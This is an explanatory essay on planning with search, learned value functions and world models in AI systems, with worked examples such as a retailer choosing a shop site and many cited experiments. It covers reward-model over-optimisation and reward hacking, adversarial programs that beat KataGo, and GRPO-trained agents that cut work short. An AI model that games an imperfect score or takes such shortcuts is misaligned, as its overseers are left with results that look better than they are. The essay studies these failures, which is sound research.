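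*PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on process reward models remains concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic can establish whether a step is correct. The paper extends the approach to questions that a model answers using retrieved documents. A step in such an answer can be logically valid but unsupported by the sources, so the reward model has to check the reasoning and compare each claim with the retrieved passages.

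## Whether values can be learned where answers cannot be checked

The second premise is that values can also be learned for open-ended tasks, where there is no game result or answer key to correct a mistaken estimate. This requires some record of outcomes to train on, and the learned estimates must stay accurate while a search looks for the highest ones.

### Where the training targets come from

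A value function learns from targets, numbers that represent how well a situation turned out. In chess, the target is the result of the game. If a retailer used an AI planner to choose the site of a second shop, the nearest equivalent would be the shop's profit. The retailer would learn that figure only after two or three years and for only one site, and a recession may have affected it more than the choice of site did. Repetition would average out the luck, but by the usual statistical standards it takes nearly 400 trials of each plan to tell one that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time. The retailer would have to open hundreds of shops to get as many results as AlphaZero could get almost instantly by playing games.

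An answer key lets a system learn without waiting for results, but someone has to know the answers already. Wang and colleagues had known answers for their mathematics problems and test cases for their programs. There is no such key for choosing a shop site, because nobody knows how the rejected sites would have done.

People can supply training targets by judging plans before anyone carries them out. AI companies already train models on human judgments for tasks such as summarising a text. They have annotators compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict the annotators' preferences, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. But the labels record only what looked good to the annotators. An experienced shopkeeper judging a plan for a new shop will notice that the site has no parking, but can't see a competitor's plans and may prefer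 a confident report to an accurate one. As plans get longer and more specialised, fewer people can judge them and each judgment takes more time.

A language model can do the judging far more cheaply, but it may fail to recognize the mistakes made by the model that wrote the plan, especially if the two are closely related.

A value function can learn to score intermediate steps from rollouts, which are repeated attempts to finish a task from the same point, but this requires a way to judge which attempts succeeded. The program also has to be able to return to that point for each new attempt. A retailer that has signed a lease, for example, can't go back to before it signed and try a different choice.

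Long tasks also weaken the training signal. In *V-VLAPS*, Ren, Salamatian and colleagues (2026) trained a value function for a simulated robot arm. The target for each state was 0.99 raised to the power of the number of decisions remaining if the attempt succeeded, and 0 if it failed. In a successful attempt, a state one decision from the end would therefore get 0.99, and a state 200 decisions away only about 0.13. Because so many targets were near zero, a network could have learned to predict zero almost everywhere, and the researchers had to discard many of the low targets before training.

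### Why searching harder magnifies errors

An imperfect score may be good enough to compare two plans but still mislead a search through thousands. Suppose the retailer's planner drafts 100 plans whose true values average 0, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. If the planner could see the true values, it could pick the best plan, which would be worth about 2.5 on average.

Now suppose the planner sees only a score, which equals the true value plus a random error. If the error also has a standard deviation of 1, the winning plan scores about 3.5 and is truly worth about 1.8. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, the winner scores about 7.9 and is worth about 0.8. So the less reliable scorer reports the more impressive winner, because a plan can come first by being good or by receiving a lucky error, and luck matters more when errors are large. Gao, Schulman and Hilton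 (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. With averages of zero, it becomes:

expected true value = score × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, the fraction is 1/(1 + 9), so only a tenth of the winning score reflects true value.

The example assumes that true values and errors are independent and normally distributed. Under those assumptions, more search never does harm. With 10,000 plans and an error of 3, the winner would score about 12.2 but have a true value of about 1.2, so a hundred times as much search adds 0.4 to the true value. Better scoring would help more. Averaging nine scorers with independent errors of 3 would reduce the error to 1, and the best of the original 100 plans would again have a true value of 1.8. Nine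 copies of the same language model would help much less, because their errors overlap.

Searching more plans can give worse results when the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. In an invented example, a scorer rates 999 plans in every 1,000 perfectly but mistakenly adds between 100 and 1,000 points to the other one. The highest-scoring of 10 plans then has a true value of about 1.5 on average, and the highest-scoring of 100 about 2.3. With 1,000 plans the average falls to 1.2, because the batch usually includes an overrated plan. With 10,000, the winner is almost always the plan with the largest error, and its true value averages about 0, the same as a plan picked at random.

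In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They considered accepting only plans whose score exceeds a threshold, and raising that threshold without limit. If the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true value of the accepted plans falls back to that of a random plan. If the errors instead have light tails, as normally distributed errors do, and the true values have no upper limit, the average grows without bound.

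The second result depends heavily on the scorer's error being independent of a plan's true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a scorer that is exact for very good and very bad plans but noisy for middling ones, with a standard deviation of 2. Its errors average zero at every level of true value, so it looks unbiased. But plans with a true value of 8 are so rare that a score of 8 almost certainly belongs to a middling plan with a large positive error. As the required score rises, the average true value of the accepted plans falls towards zero, even though no error has a heavy tail.

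Developers often limit such damage by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They usually measure this distance by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions of the model give to the same outputs. Kwa and colleagues showed that this safeguard can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. A model can behave almost exactly as before but, very rarely, produce an answer with an enormous score. This can raise its average score without limit while the KL divergence stays tiny and the true value does not improve.

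Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for text that would fool one of the models, they found only modest scores. These results are reassuring about those models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. In some fields, the true outcomes are themselves heavy-tailed. In their example of an agent that trades shares, capping the reward would limit extreme errors but would also teach the agent to ignore huge gains and losses. The retailer has a similar problem if a few exceptional shops earn most of the profit in its trade.

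### Over-optimisation in practice

Over-optimisation means selecting so hard on an imperfect score that the score rises while the real result stalls or worsens. To measure it without paying for huge numbers of human judgments, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the source of truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it from its comparisons. They then selected answers with the smaller models and checked them against the large one. The true reward rose at first and later fell, both when they picked the best of many answers and when they trained the language model by reinforcement learning. For picking the best of n answers, the gain followed a simple curve:

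gain = d · (α − β · d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the KL divergence for this method is log n − (n − 1)/n. The number α describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at about 150 answers and falls to zero at about 24 million. The researchers chose the form of the curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000.

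Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because they only slow the gains. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true values, because the same features of an answer raise its score and lower its quality. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, so over-optimisation was a matter of degree. A larger language model exploited the reward model no more than a smaller one did, but the experiment compared only two sizes.

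In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much more data would help. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each to choose among up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. The highest true reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Taken literally, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. A plain logarithm, under which it would take a million, fitted almost as well. The experiment can't settle which law is right, but returns diminish rapidly under both. The judge was again a reward model. The test prompts came from the same broad collection as the training prompts, so new kinds of tasks could be harder.

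The theory behind this law also implies that the number of answers worth searching through grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons in the data, and that searching through more risks over-optimisation. An organisation can get more search by renting more computers, but getting more comparisons for the shop-site problem requires more judgments about shop sites.

Researchers have found the same pattern when models spend extra computation on a single question. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that true reward inevitably rises and then falls under a broad class of selection methods, including picking the best of n answers by an imperfect score. It proposes hedging, which means tuning how strongly the system relies on the score. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rose and then fell as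 ordinary selection considered more answers. Accuracy kept improving when the researchers made the selection pessimistic, an approach from reinforcement learning that marks down estimates with little supporting evidence. The decline is therefore avoidable in some cases, at least on familiar school problems.

Tree search applies an imperfect score repeatedly, and each time it may discard the only good branch. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared search guided by a learned score with writing many separate solutions. They counted a problem as solved if any finished solution was right. On MATH, search guided by a value model did better when each method produced a single solution. Separate attempts overtook it at four solutions per problem and led by about 20 percentage points at 32. In at least 77% of the failures they analysed,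 the search had discarded a partial solution that could still have led to the right answer.

The flaw was worst on the hardest problems, where a planner would most need help. On the hardest level of MATH, search trailed separate attempts by 24 points when each method produced 32 solutions, and by 33 when the training data left that level out. Choosing branches with some randomness, so that a low score didn't always eliminate them, reduced the losses. The study used models with seven billion parameters and did not test whether a larger value model would do better. Its measure also favours separate attempts, because it counts any right answer among the 32, which is useful only to someone who can recognise it. Without a checker, both methods have to rely on a score to choose an answer. The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also tried search with a learned value model and gave it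 up.

### How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

Go offers about the best conditions there are for learning values. Even so, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs that reliably beat KataGo, a leading program built on AlphaZero's method. Training one of them took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search, and 88% when KataGo examined only eight positions per move. It played so poorly that even human amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to pass, which can end a game, while KataGo was behind on points.

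That attack exploited a flaw in the policy that deeper search could overcome. Another attack in the same research also worked against deep search, winning more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, then captured the group. Deeper search helped little because the value function made the same mistake throughout the tree, so averaging could not cancel it.

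KataGo remains superhuman against ordinary opponents, so its learned values are still useful. But the weakness shows that values can work very well on familiar positions and be badly wrong on positions that self-play rarely produces. In Go, the researchers had to train an opponent to find those errors. A planner that searches for the highest-scoring plan may find similar errors by itself, because overrating a plan makes the planner more likely to choose it.

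### Critics for language agents

None of this rules out learning values accurate enough to be useful. Even the worst scorer in the example with normally distributed errors picked plans that were better than average. Training can also keep correcting the value function as the agent improves, whereas most over-optimisation experiments held the reward model fixed.

Several research groups trained Q-functions or value functions for language agents in 2025. *QLASS* estimated the value of each action from results further down a tree of attempts, and used these estimates to guide agents through simulated shopping, household tasks and simple science experiments. *Digi-Q* learned from recorded attempts to operate Android phones, and trained the agent to prefer the actions with the highest estimated values. *Planning without Search* trained a small model to predict the good and bad outcomes that might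 follow from an agent's next thought, so that the agent could revise the thought before acting. Its tests included a social deduction game and conversations in which the agent tried to persuade someone. A value function can learn from the result of such a conversation, which a program can record, even though no answer key lists the right thing to say.

In October 2026, Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, tested a learned critic on longer tasks. A critic is a value function that helps to train a policy. Their agents worked through many rounds of searching and reading, and wrote themselves a summary whenever their working memory filled up. The critic estimated the chance of success at each summary. The training program then returned to selected summaries, let the agent continue from there, and combined the critic's estimate with the results:

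V′ = (V + n · G) / (1 + n)

The new estimate is (V + nG)/(n + 1), where V is the critic's estimate, n is the number of continuations and G is their average result. If the critic predicts 0.4 and the agent then succeeds in all three continuations, the new estimate is (0.4 + 3)/4 = 0.85. The work between two summaries is credited with the change in this value, so work that raises it from 0.3 to 0.8 gets a credit of 0.5. The results are also used to train the critic.

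The program chooses the summaries where another attempt should most reduce the critic's error, whereas search usually concentrates on the places with the highest scores. In a test on fixed trees of attempts, this method reduced the error faster than choosing summaries at random. Comparisons with repeated attempts also showed that the critic ranked unfinished tasks more accurately as training went on.

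Jiang and colleagues compared FOCUS with two methods that don't use a learned critic. GRPO scores complete attempts at the same task against one another, and VinePPO estimates the value of intermediate points purely by running more attempts from them. All three methods trained the same nine-billion-parameter model with the same budget for generating text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on tasks kept out of training.

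| Task | Before training | GRPO | VinePPO | FOCUS | FOCUS minus GRPO (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying tax and airline rules (DeonticBench) | 45.9 | 52.4 | 49.4 | 56.5 | +4.1 (0.6 to 7.7) |
| Answering hard questions from a document collection (BrowseComp-Plus) | 29.7 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 55.4 | +7.2 (2.4 to 12.1) |
| Finding the code file to change, first guess (LocBench) | 62.1 | 70.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 | +2.3 (−1.2 to 8.1) |
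| The same, within five guesses | 67.8 | 80.5 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 0.0 (−2.3 to 2.3) |

The gains on the document questions and the legal tasks are good evidence that a critic can learn to judge work that is far from finished. FOCUS showed no gain on the hardest legal questions, scoring 26.8% against GRPO's 28.2%. With a 27-billion-parameter model, its lead over GRPO on the legal tasks shrank to 2 points, and the interval included zero.

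Late in training, the agents trained with GRPO made far fewer tool calls and often submitted an answer straight after writing a summary, even when they still had material to read. The FOCUS agents kept working through the material. The researchers suspect that GRPO rewards shortcuts because it gives every step of a successful attempt the same credit. This difference in behavior matters more for a planner than a few points of accuracy, because long plans depend on steps whose benefit appears only later.

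Every task in these tests still had a reference answer, and the program could return to a saved summary any number of times. FOCUS therefore extends learned values to long tasks but not to tasks without a checker.

### Judges and rubrics as rewards

Judging a piece of work is often easier than producing it, which is the best reason to think the premise could hold on tasks without an answer key. A reader who couldn't write a good summary can still tell when one leaves out the main point. Companies have trained chatbots on human preferences for years, and the resulting models follow instructions far better than the ones they started from. The experiments on over-optimisation also support the premise, since the true reward nearly always rose before it fell. In the study by Aouad and colleagues, the true reward rose on prompts that the reward models had never seen, from a collection covering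 code, mathematics and many other subjects.

A rubric narrows the judge's task. Developers can give a language model a list of questions about a medical answer, such as whether it recommends urgent care for chest pain or warns about a drug interaction, instead of asking how good the answer is overall. Each question is close to something a program could check, so the judge has less room for error. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used such lists to train a model on medical and scientific questions, and that model did better on a separate set of health questions than one trained with a single overall grade.

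The hard part is then writing the rubric, whether a person or a model does it. A rubric for the retailer's plan could give marks for comparing rents, counting passing customers and naming nearby competitors. A plan could earn full marks and still choose a bad site, and a planner that searches hard for full marks will tend to find plans that neglect whatever the rubric leaves out. Experts can add missing items as they discover them when the work is familiar, but nobody yet knows what the rubric should include for a new kind of work.

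Slow feedback can still correct a judge. A retailer with 500 shops can compare the judge's opinions of old plans with the profits that followed and learn which opinions were accurate. Insurers and banks already have decades of similar records. So there is data for learning values for some real-world decisions, mostly those where many similar decisions have known results. The premise that values can be learned is weakest for decisions that are both rare and new, such as how to respond to an unprecedented crisis.

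### Whether values carry over to new tasks

A planner would not need results for every kind of task if the values it learned on some tasks carried over to others. Earlier work that Ren and colleagues built on supports this possibility. A small network used the internal activations of a general-purpose robot model to predict whether the robot would succeed, including on tasks outside its training data. Robot models may therefore already contain a fairly general signal of how well a task is going.

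Ren and colleagues tested whether such a signal could guide a search. They used a robot model to propose movements and Monte Carlo tree search to compare them in a simulator, with and without a learned value function. Search without the value function beat the robot model acting alone by about 27 percentage points. With ten minutes of search per attempt, both versions succeeded 87.4% of the time overall. With thirty minutes, search succeeded 91.6% of the time with the value function and 88.4% without it.

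At the start of a task, every possible movement was still far from success, and the value function gave them all similarly low scores. It became useful only when the search went deep enough to reach states where the good branches were closer to success than the bad ones. This is a problem for long plans in general, because the early choices matter most and are the hardest to score.

In this case more search helped the value function, whereas in the mathematics experiments it exposed the verifier's faults. One likely reason is that the simulator could confirm success when the search reached it, so a wrong estimate wasted time but could not cause a failure to be counted as a success. The researchers trained a separate value function for each group of tasks on four of the ten starting positions, then tested it on the other six, which were new arrangements of familiar tasks. The mathematics experiments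 came closer to testing a new task by leaving a level of difficulty out of the training data. Yu and colleagues found that when each method produced one solution, the value model improved results by 14 points on a medium level it had not trained on, but by only about 1 point on the hardest level, which was harder than anything in the training data.

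## Whether a model can search ahead in the real world

The third premise is that a system can predict the consequences of its actions well enough to search over them. AlphaZero and AlphaProof could search this way because they had exact rules and could undo any step. In the real world, a planner usually has no exact rules and can't undo its actions, so it needs another way to find out where an action would lead and to return to the starting point.

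### Three ways to try out an action

A system can carry out an action in the real environment and then restore a saved state. Programmers often do this when they copy the code, make a change, run the tests, and return to the copy if the tests fail. The result is exact because the environment itself produces it. But the method works only where a program can save and restore everything that matters, and each trial takes as long as the real action.

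A simulator is a program that imitates the environment. A planner can copy it, reset it and often run it faster than real time, but somebody has to build it, and a plan that works in the simulator may fail in the real world. In the robot experiments described earlier, Ren and colleagues used the same simulator for planning and for testing the plans, so the search had an accurate model of everything the test could contain. A robot in a real kitchen would not have such a model.

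A learned world model predicts results from past experience, as MuZero's does. A language model can do this too, since its training text describes what usually happens when people press buttons, cut prices or sign contracts. Zhu and colleagues point out that a language model can serve as the policy, the value function or the world model. Imagined actions have no side effects, so a planner can undo them freely, but the model's predictions may be wrong.

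### Growing trees and growing errors

Ten options at each of twenty steps make 10²⁰ possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years. If the policy leaves only three options at each step, about 3.5 billion sequences remain, and the same computer could check them in a few seconds. On a website, where every page takes a moment to load, even 3.5 billion is far too many. Searches there also stop after a few steps and use the value function to estimate how good the resulting state is. *WebOperator* (2025), a method for web tasks, considers three options at each point and allows 20 search steps for a whole task. Pruning this heavily is risky when the right action is an unusual one, because the policy may never propose it.

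Prediction errors also grow with the length of the plan. If a predictor is right 99% of the time at each step, a 100-step forecast is entirely correct only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, the figure is 90%. These figures hold only if errors are independent and nothing corrects them. In practice, one error can cause others, because the next prediction starts from the mistaken one.

The same arithmetic applies to carrying out a plan. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that makes 80% of its decisions correctly. It would get through 20 steps without a mistake only about 1% of the time, although an agent that notices its mistakes can do much better.

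Planning in larger steps reduces both the number of sequences to search and the build-up of prediction errors. A traveller planning a holiday treats "fly to Rome" as one step and leaves out the walk to the gate. Grouping twenty steps into five larger ones, still with ten options each, cuts 10²⁰ sequences to 100,000. If a planner groups 100 steps into ten and predicts each group with 99% accuracy, the whole forecast is right about 90% of the time. Ren and colleagues' robot search used larger steps, with each branch made up of a short series of movements. But a large step is only predictable if something can carry it out reliably. A planner can rely on "fly to Rome" because airlines provide the flights, but "win over the supplier" may fail in ways the planner did not anticipate.

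Replanning reduces the effect of prediction errors. A planner can take one step, observe the result and plan again, so it never has to rely on a 100-step forecast. If it looks five steps ahead and each prediction is 99% accurate, all five will be right about 95% of the time. Engineers call this model predictive control and have long used it to run machinery. It works only if the planner can detect mistakes while it can still correct them. Replanning does little for a retailer who signs a ten-year lease and learns a month later that the street is about to close.

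Many prediction errors don't affect a planner's choice. To choose between two sites, the retailer needs to know which will earn more, but not exactly how much. If only one error in ten affects the choice, a predictor that is right 99% of the time per step makes an error that matters in only 0.1% of steps. Schrittwieser and colleagues built MuZero on this principle. But a planner that compares many options tends to select those whose results the model overrates, just as it tends to select those that a value function overrates.

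Compounding errors are therefore a weak argument against long plans in general, but a much stronger one against plans with irreversible early steps and effects that nobody can see until much later.

### Searching on copies of websites

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) tested search on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a page of classified advertisements. In one task, the agent had to find two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand and add both to a comparison list. The language model GPT-4o proposed up to five actions on each page, such as clicking a link or typing a search, and the program carried them out to test their effects.

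GPT-4o also served as the value function. It used screenshots to score the task as complete (1), on the way to completion (0.5) or neither (0), and the program averaged 20 of these scores. The search continued from the highest-scoring page, explored up to five actions ahead, and examined at most 20 pages before it chose which actions to take.

On VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks that involve images, search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%, compared with 89% for people. On the 812 tasks of WebArena, it raised the rate from 15.0% to 19.2%, compared with 78% for people. Newer models have made the absolute scores out of date, but the comparison still shows how much search added to a given model.

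Much of the benefit came from looking one step ahead. On a sample of 200 tasks, the agent solved 24.5% without search, 32.0% when it looked one action ahead, and 37.0% when it looked five ahead. Running the agent several times from the start and choosing the attempt that GPT-4o rated highest worked less well than search, with success levelling off at about 30%. Returning to a point partway through an attempt was evidently useful, as it had been in the Game of 24.

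Koh and colleagues then replaced GPT-4o's judgments with the benchmark's own check for success, which judges finished tasks perfectly, but the agent still solved only 43.5%. The policy may never have proposed the right actions, or the search may have been too short. The agent stopped after five actions, while the hardest tasks usually take a person ten or more. Search raised success on those tasks only from 10.2% to 14.9%, compared with 12.7% to 22.2% on tasks of four to nine actions.

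The program returned to earlier pages by resetting the entire website and repeating the actions that had led there, because a browser's back button can lose text the program has typed. But the program can't reset a live shop after placing an order. Koh and colleagues suggest training a classifier to recognise such destructive actions so that the search can avoid them. This would make the search safer, but it would exclude purchases, deletions and messages to other people, which are often the steps where looking ahead is most valuable.

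### Software that nobody can rewind

Zainullina and colleagues argue that coding agents often work in environments that a program cannot reliably save, which makes tree search difficult even though files are easy to copy. Such an agent usually works in a container, an isolated part of a computer with its own files and running programs. Tools for saving a container can lose shared memory or break the links between background processes. Repeating all the agent's actions in a new container is slow and may lead to a different state because timing and random numbers vary.

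The researchers tested two kinds of search that need no saved states. In one-step lookahead, the agent proposes four actions, a Q-function scores them, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one. In the other method, the agent makes several complete attempts in new containers, and the Q-function chooses among them. They trained the Q-function on 80,000 attempts at fixing bugs. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a sample of 50 from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests for the solutions. An agent that stopped without submitting a solution could start again up to ten times.

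| Method | Agent based on Qwen, an open model | Agent based on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| One-step lookahead | 32.4 | 29.2 |
| Choosing among 5 attempts | 32.3 | 34.0 |
| Both, with 5 attempts | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Both, with 10 attempts | 44.1 | Not tested |

The Qwen agent solved 40.8% of the full set of 500 problems with eight proposed actions and 15 attempts. The Q-function also helped GPT-4o, although it wasn't trained on any of GPT-4o's attempts.

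This matters for the third premise because a Q-function scores an action without describing its results. A system with a good enough Q-function can choose well without a world model or a way to undo its actions. However, the researchers could get 80,000 attempts only because each one began in a new container and ended with an automatic test. Choosing among complete attempts also requires restarting the whole task, which a company opening a shop can't do.

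*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng et al., October 2026) describes a system that does return to saved states. For software tasks, it saves a snapshot of the code and a short summary written by a language model. The same model alternates between two roles. In the first, it reads the summaries of all saved states, chooses a state to resume and writes an instruction for what to do next. In the second, it sees only the history that led to that state and carries out the instruction. The harness, the software that gives the model tools and memory, restores the files but does not decide where to search.

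TreeFlex lets the model compare all the branches instead of using a value function to score each one. Li and colleagues designed it this way because, they argue, a branch's usefulness changes as other branches produce new evidence. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, mainly on whether the finished solution passed the tests. After training, it solved 54.9% of SWE-bench Verified. FoldAgent, a system that can send subtasks to temporary branches but can't resume them later, solved 43.3% with the same nine-billion-parameter model.

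The 11.6-point difference probably overstates what the tree contributed. Under FoldAgent's original instructions, the model hardly ever used its branches. When Li and colleagues rewrote the instructions, FoldAgent solved 49.5% before any reinforcement learning, close to TreeFlex's 51.1% at the same stage. Training then lowered the rewritten version to 45.2%, partly because its reward required a formal finishing command that the final test did not. TreeFlex also averaged 29 minutes per attempt after training, compared with about 6 for the original FoldAgent.

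Training also changed how TreeFlex used its tree. The model went back to an earlier state in 12.2% of attempts, down from 43.0% before training, while its success rate rose. One explanation is that a better policy makes fewer mistakes that require going back. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so the result may not hold for other models or longer training.

Some real tasks allow backtracking without saved states, because looking something up leaves the world as it was. *TreeSeeker* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied this to difficult research questions on the web. For each part of a question, a language model rated the choices of continuing a line of inquiry, trying another, or giving one up and going back. Each rating was the expected progress plus the information the choice might provide, minus the risk of being misled. TreeSeeker scored 56.3 on one set of research questions,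 and disabling its branching and returning lowered the score by 8.3 points. A planner can therefore search widely while it gathers information, even if it can only act once.

### A language model as the simulator

An agent that can't undo an action can try to predict the result first. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built a web agent called WebDreamer that does this. To find a disk in an online shop, for example, the agent could click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" in the search box. For each option, a language model writes a short description of how the page would change. GPT-4o scores the predicted results, and the agent carries out the option with the highest score. It then looks at the real page and repeats the process.

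The table compares success rates when different models made the predictions. The VisualWebArena column covers 233 tasks on copied websites, and the other two columns cover 100 and 104 tasks on live websites.

| What predicted the results of actions | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the agent acted at once) | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
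| A small general model | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| The same small model, trained on web actions | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| The website itself, through tree search | 26.2 | Not feasible | Not feasible |

On the copied websites, planning with predicted results gave most of the benefit of planning with real ones, in much less time. A shopping task took about 88 seconds without planning, 179 with predicted results and 786 with real tree search. When Gu and colleagues removed the predictions and had the model score the proposed actions directly, most of the improvement disappeared, so the predictions themselves were useful. The gains on live websites come from small samples, and five more successes in 104 tasks could easily be luck.

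The small model improved after training on 3.1 million web actions. A program had collected them by clicking and typing on public web pages, and another model had described what changed each time. Such data is easy to gather because the result of a click appears immediately, unlike the result of a business decision.

WebDreamer worked best when it looked only one step ahead. With two or three steps, it still did better than the agent without planning, but by less. The model tended to simulate convenient next actions, such as clicking a button that was not on the page it had predicted. The resulting errors were biased towards the agent's goal rather than random, so every option seemed to lead to success and the scores no longer separated good choices from bad ones.

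### What earlier work on learned models found

Before language agents became common, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied the value of planning with learned models. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, they examined MuZero's components to see where its planning helped. They tested it on eight tasks, including Atari games, a small version of Go, a box-pushing puzzle, and the control of simulated bodies. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy got 0% and the full system got 100%.

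A version that used its model to look only one step ahead during training, and did not search when choosing actions, typically reached 46.7%. Using deeper search to compute the training targets raised the score to 68.5%. Using deeper search only to choose actions during training, which gave the system better games to learn from, raised it to 66.7%. Planning was most useful for learning, and looking just two steps ahead worked surprisingly well even in Go.

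Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether planning helped in mazes that the system had not seen in training. With a good enough model, the system could handle mazes that differed slightly from the training mazes, but planning alone did not produce strong performance in unfamiliar ones. In these experiments, the system had to rely mostly on what its networks had learned to handle new situations. This is evidence against the idea that adding search to a narrow system will make it general.

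Search is most useful when it finds actions the policy would not have taken, but a learned model may be least reliable for those actions. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's model became inaccurate when evaluating policies unlike the one that collected its training data, which limited how much planning could improve on that policy. Similarly, a model trained only on a retailer's usual small discounts would have trouble predicting the effect of giving everything away for a day.

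Both studies are dated, and they concern networks trained from scratch on single games. A language model has learned from descriptions of many kinds of actions, including many that no single agent would take. It may therefore predict the results of unusual actions better than MuZero did, but WebDreamer's trouble with a second step shows that broad knowledge doesn't remove the problem.

### How agents plan now

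*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on language agents and long tasks, published from 2024 to mid-2026. Of the 182 classified as mainly about planning, 162 dealt with breaking a task into parts, 11 with world models and 9 with search. These counts are rough, because one person classified the papers with the help of keyword rules, each paper got only one label, and the survey leaves out unpublished company systems. Still, explicit search is clearly a small part of published work on agents.

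Most of the systems in the survey make a plan and revise it as they go. The best approach seems to depend on how predictable the environment is. In one study of well-defined tasks with data tools, an agent that wrote a complete plan and changed it only when necessary was as accurate as one that thought again before every action, and it used a third to a half as much text. In less predictable settings, early plans often contain steps that turn out to be impossible, and researchers have moved towards frequent replanning or search.

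Chen and colleagues describe drift, where the imagined world gradually departs from the real one, as a recurring problem for learned world models. A model that forgets earlier details also can't plan reliably beyond what it remembers. One system in the survey reduced drift by learning explicit rules from the environment and correcting its predictions to match. Other researchers have proposed planning with general types of action when there are too many specific ones to compare, which again means planning in larger steps.

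The survey also warns that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, from which the Verified set is drawn, are due to weak tests or to problems the model had seen in training. This casts more doubt on the percentages for Zainullina and colleagues' agents and for TreeFlex than on comparisons between methods that use the same model.

The experiments support the third premise for software, information-gathering, and about one step ahead on a website. They do not show that a model can predict how a business or a political campaign will unfold over dozens of steps. But an agent may not need to meet the premise in full to be capable. Chen and colleagues report that the length of the tasks that agents can complete has grown roughly exponentially. Few published systems used explicit search during that period.

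### When other people respond to the plan

A web page responds to a click the same way whatever the reason for it, but a rival may react to what a price cut seems to reveal about a company's intentions. Planning among people therefore means predicting what they will believe as well as what they will do, while they are also trying to predict the planner.

The board game Diplomacy isolates the problem of predicting other people, because its rules are exact and only the players' choices are uncertain. Seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. If each of a player's six opponents has just ten plausible sets of moves, those moves can combine in a million ways in a single turn. Koh and colleagues cite a 2020 program that played a version of the game without messages and achieved the best results of its time by looking one step ahead.

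Cicero, a program that Meta researchers presented in *Science* in 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy in English. It had learned from records of human games. On each turn, it used the board and the conversation to predict the other players' moves, chose its own moves based on those predictions, and wrote messages consistent with its intended moves. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

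Cicero is good evidence that a program can plan around people's likely responses, even when they can talk, bargain and lie. However, it evaluated its messages only in terms of the current turn's moves, and did not model how a promise might affect another player's trust several turns later. It also had a large record of people playing the same game, whereas a retailer negotiating with a new supplier may have no comparable record.

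A planner working for a retailer could rehearse a negotiation many times with a language model playing the supplier. The rehearsals might be useful, but the real negotiation happens only once, so the planner would have little chance to find out how accurate they were. And if the supplier learns that the retailer prepares this way, it may bargain differently from the suppliers in the model's training data.

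## Planning without an explicit search tree

Most published language agents do not run explicit search, so the argument may not depend on it. If a network can look ahead without a search program, the difficulty of saving states, scoring branches and pruning trees affects only one design.

### Four places where search can happen

A language model can help solve the wedding puzzle in several ways. A program outside the model can store half-finished seating charts and ask the model to score them. A developer can also run that program in advance on a million weddings and train the model on the finished charts, so that it later seats guests well without the program. The model can also try out placements in its written reasoning, for example by putting Louise at the first table, finding that Margaret then has nowhere to sit, and going back. Or it can do something similar in its activations, the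 numbers a network computes between its input and its output, and write down only a good first placement.

| Where the search happens | Example | What an inspector could examine |
|---|---|---|
| A program around the model | Tree of Thoughts, AlphaProof | Stored branches and their scores |
| The making of training data | Chess networks that imitate a search engine | The developer's records, but no search in the finished model |
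| The written reasoning | o1, DeepSeek-R1 | The text, if the developer shares it |
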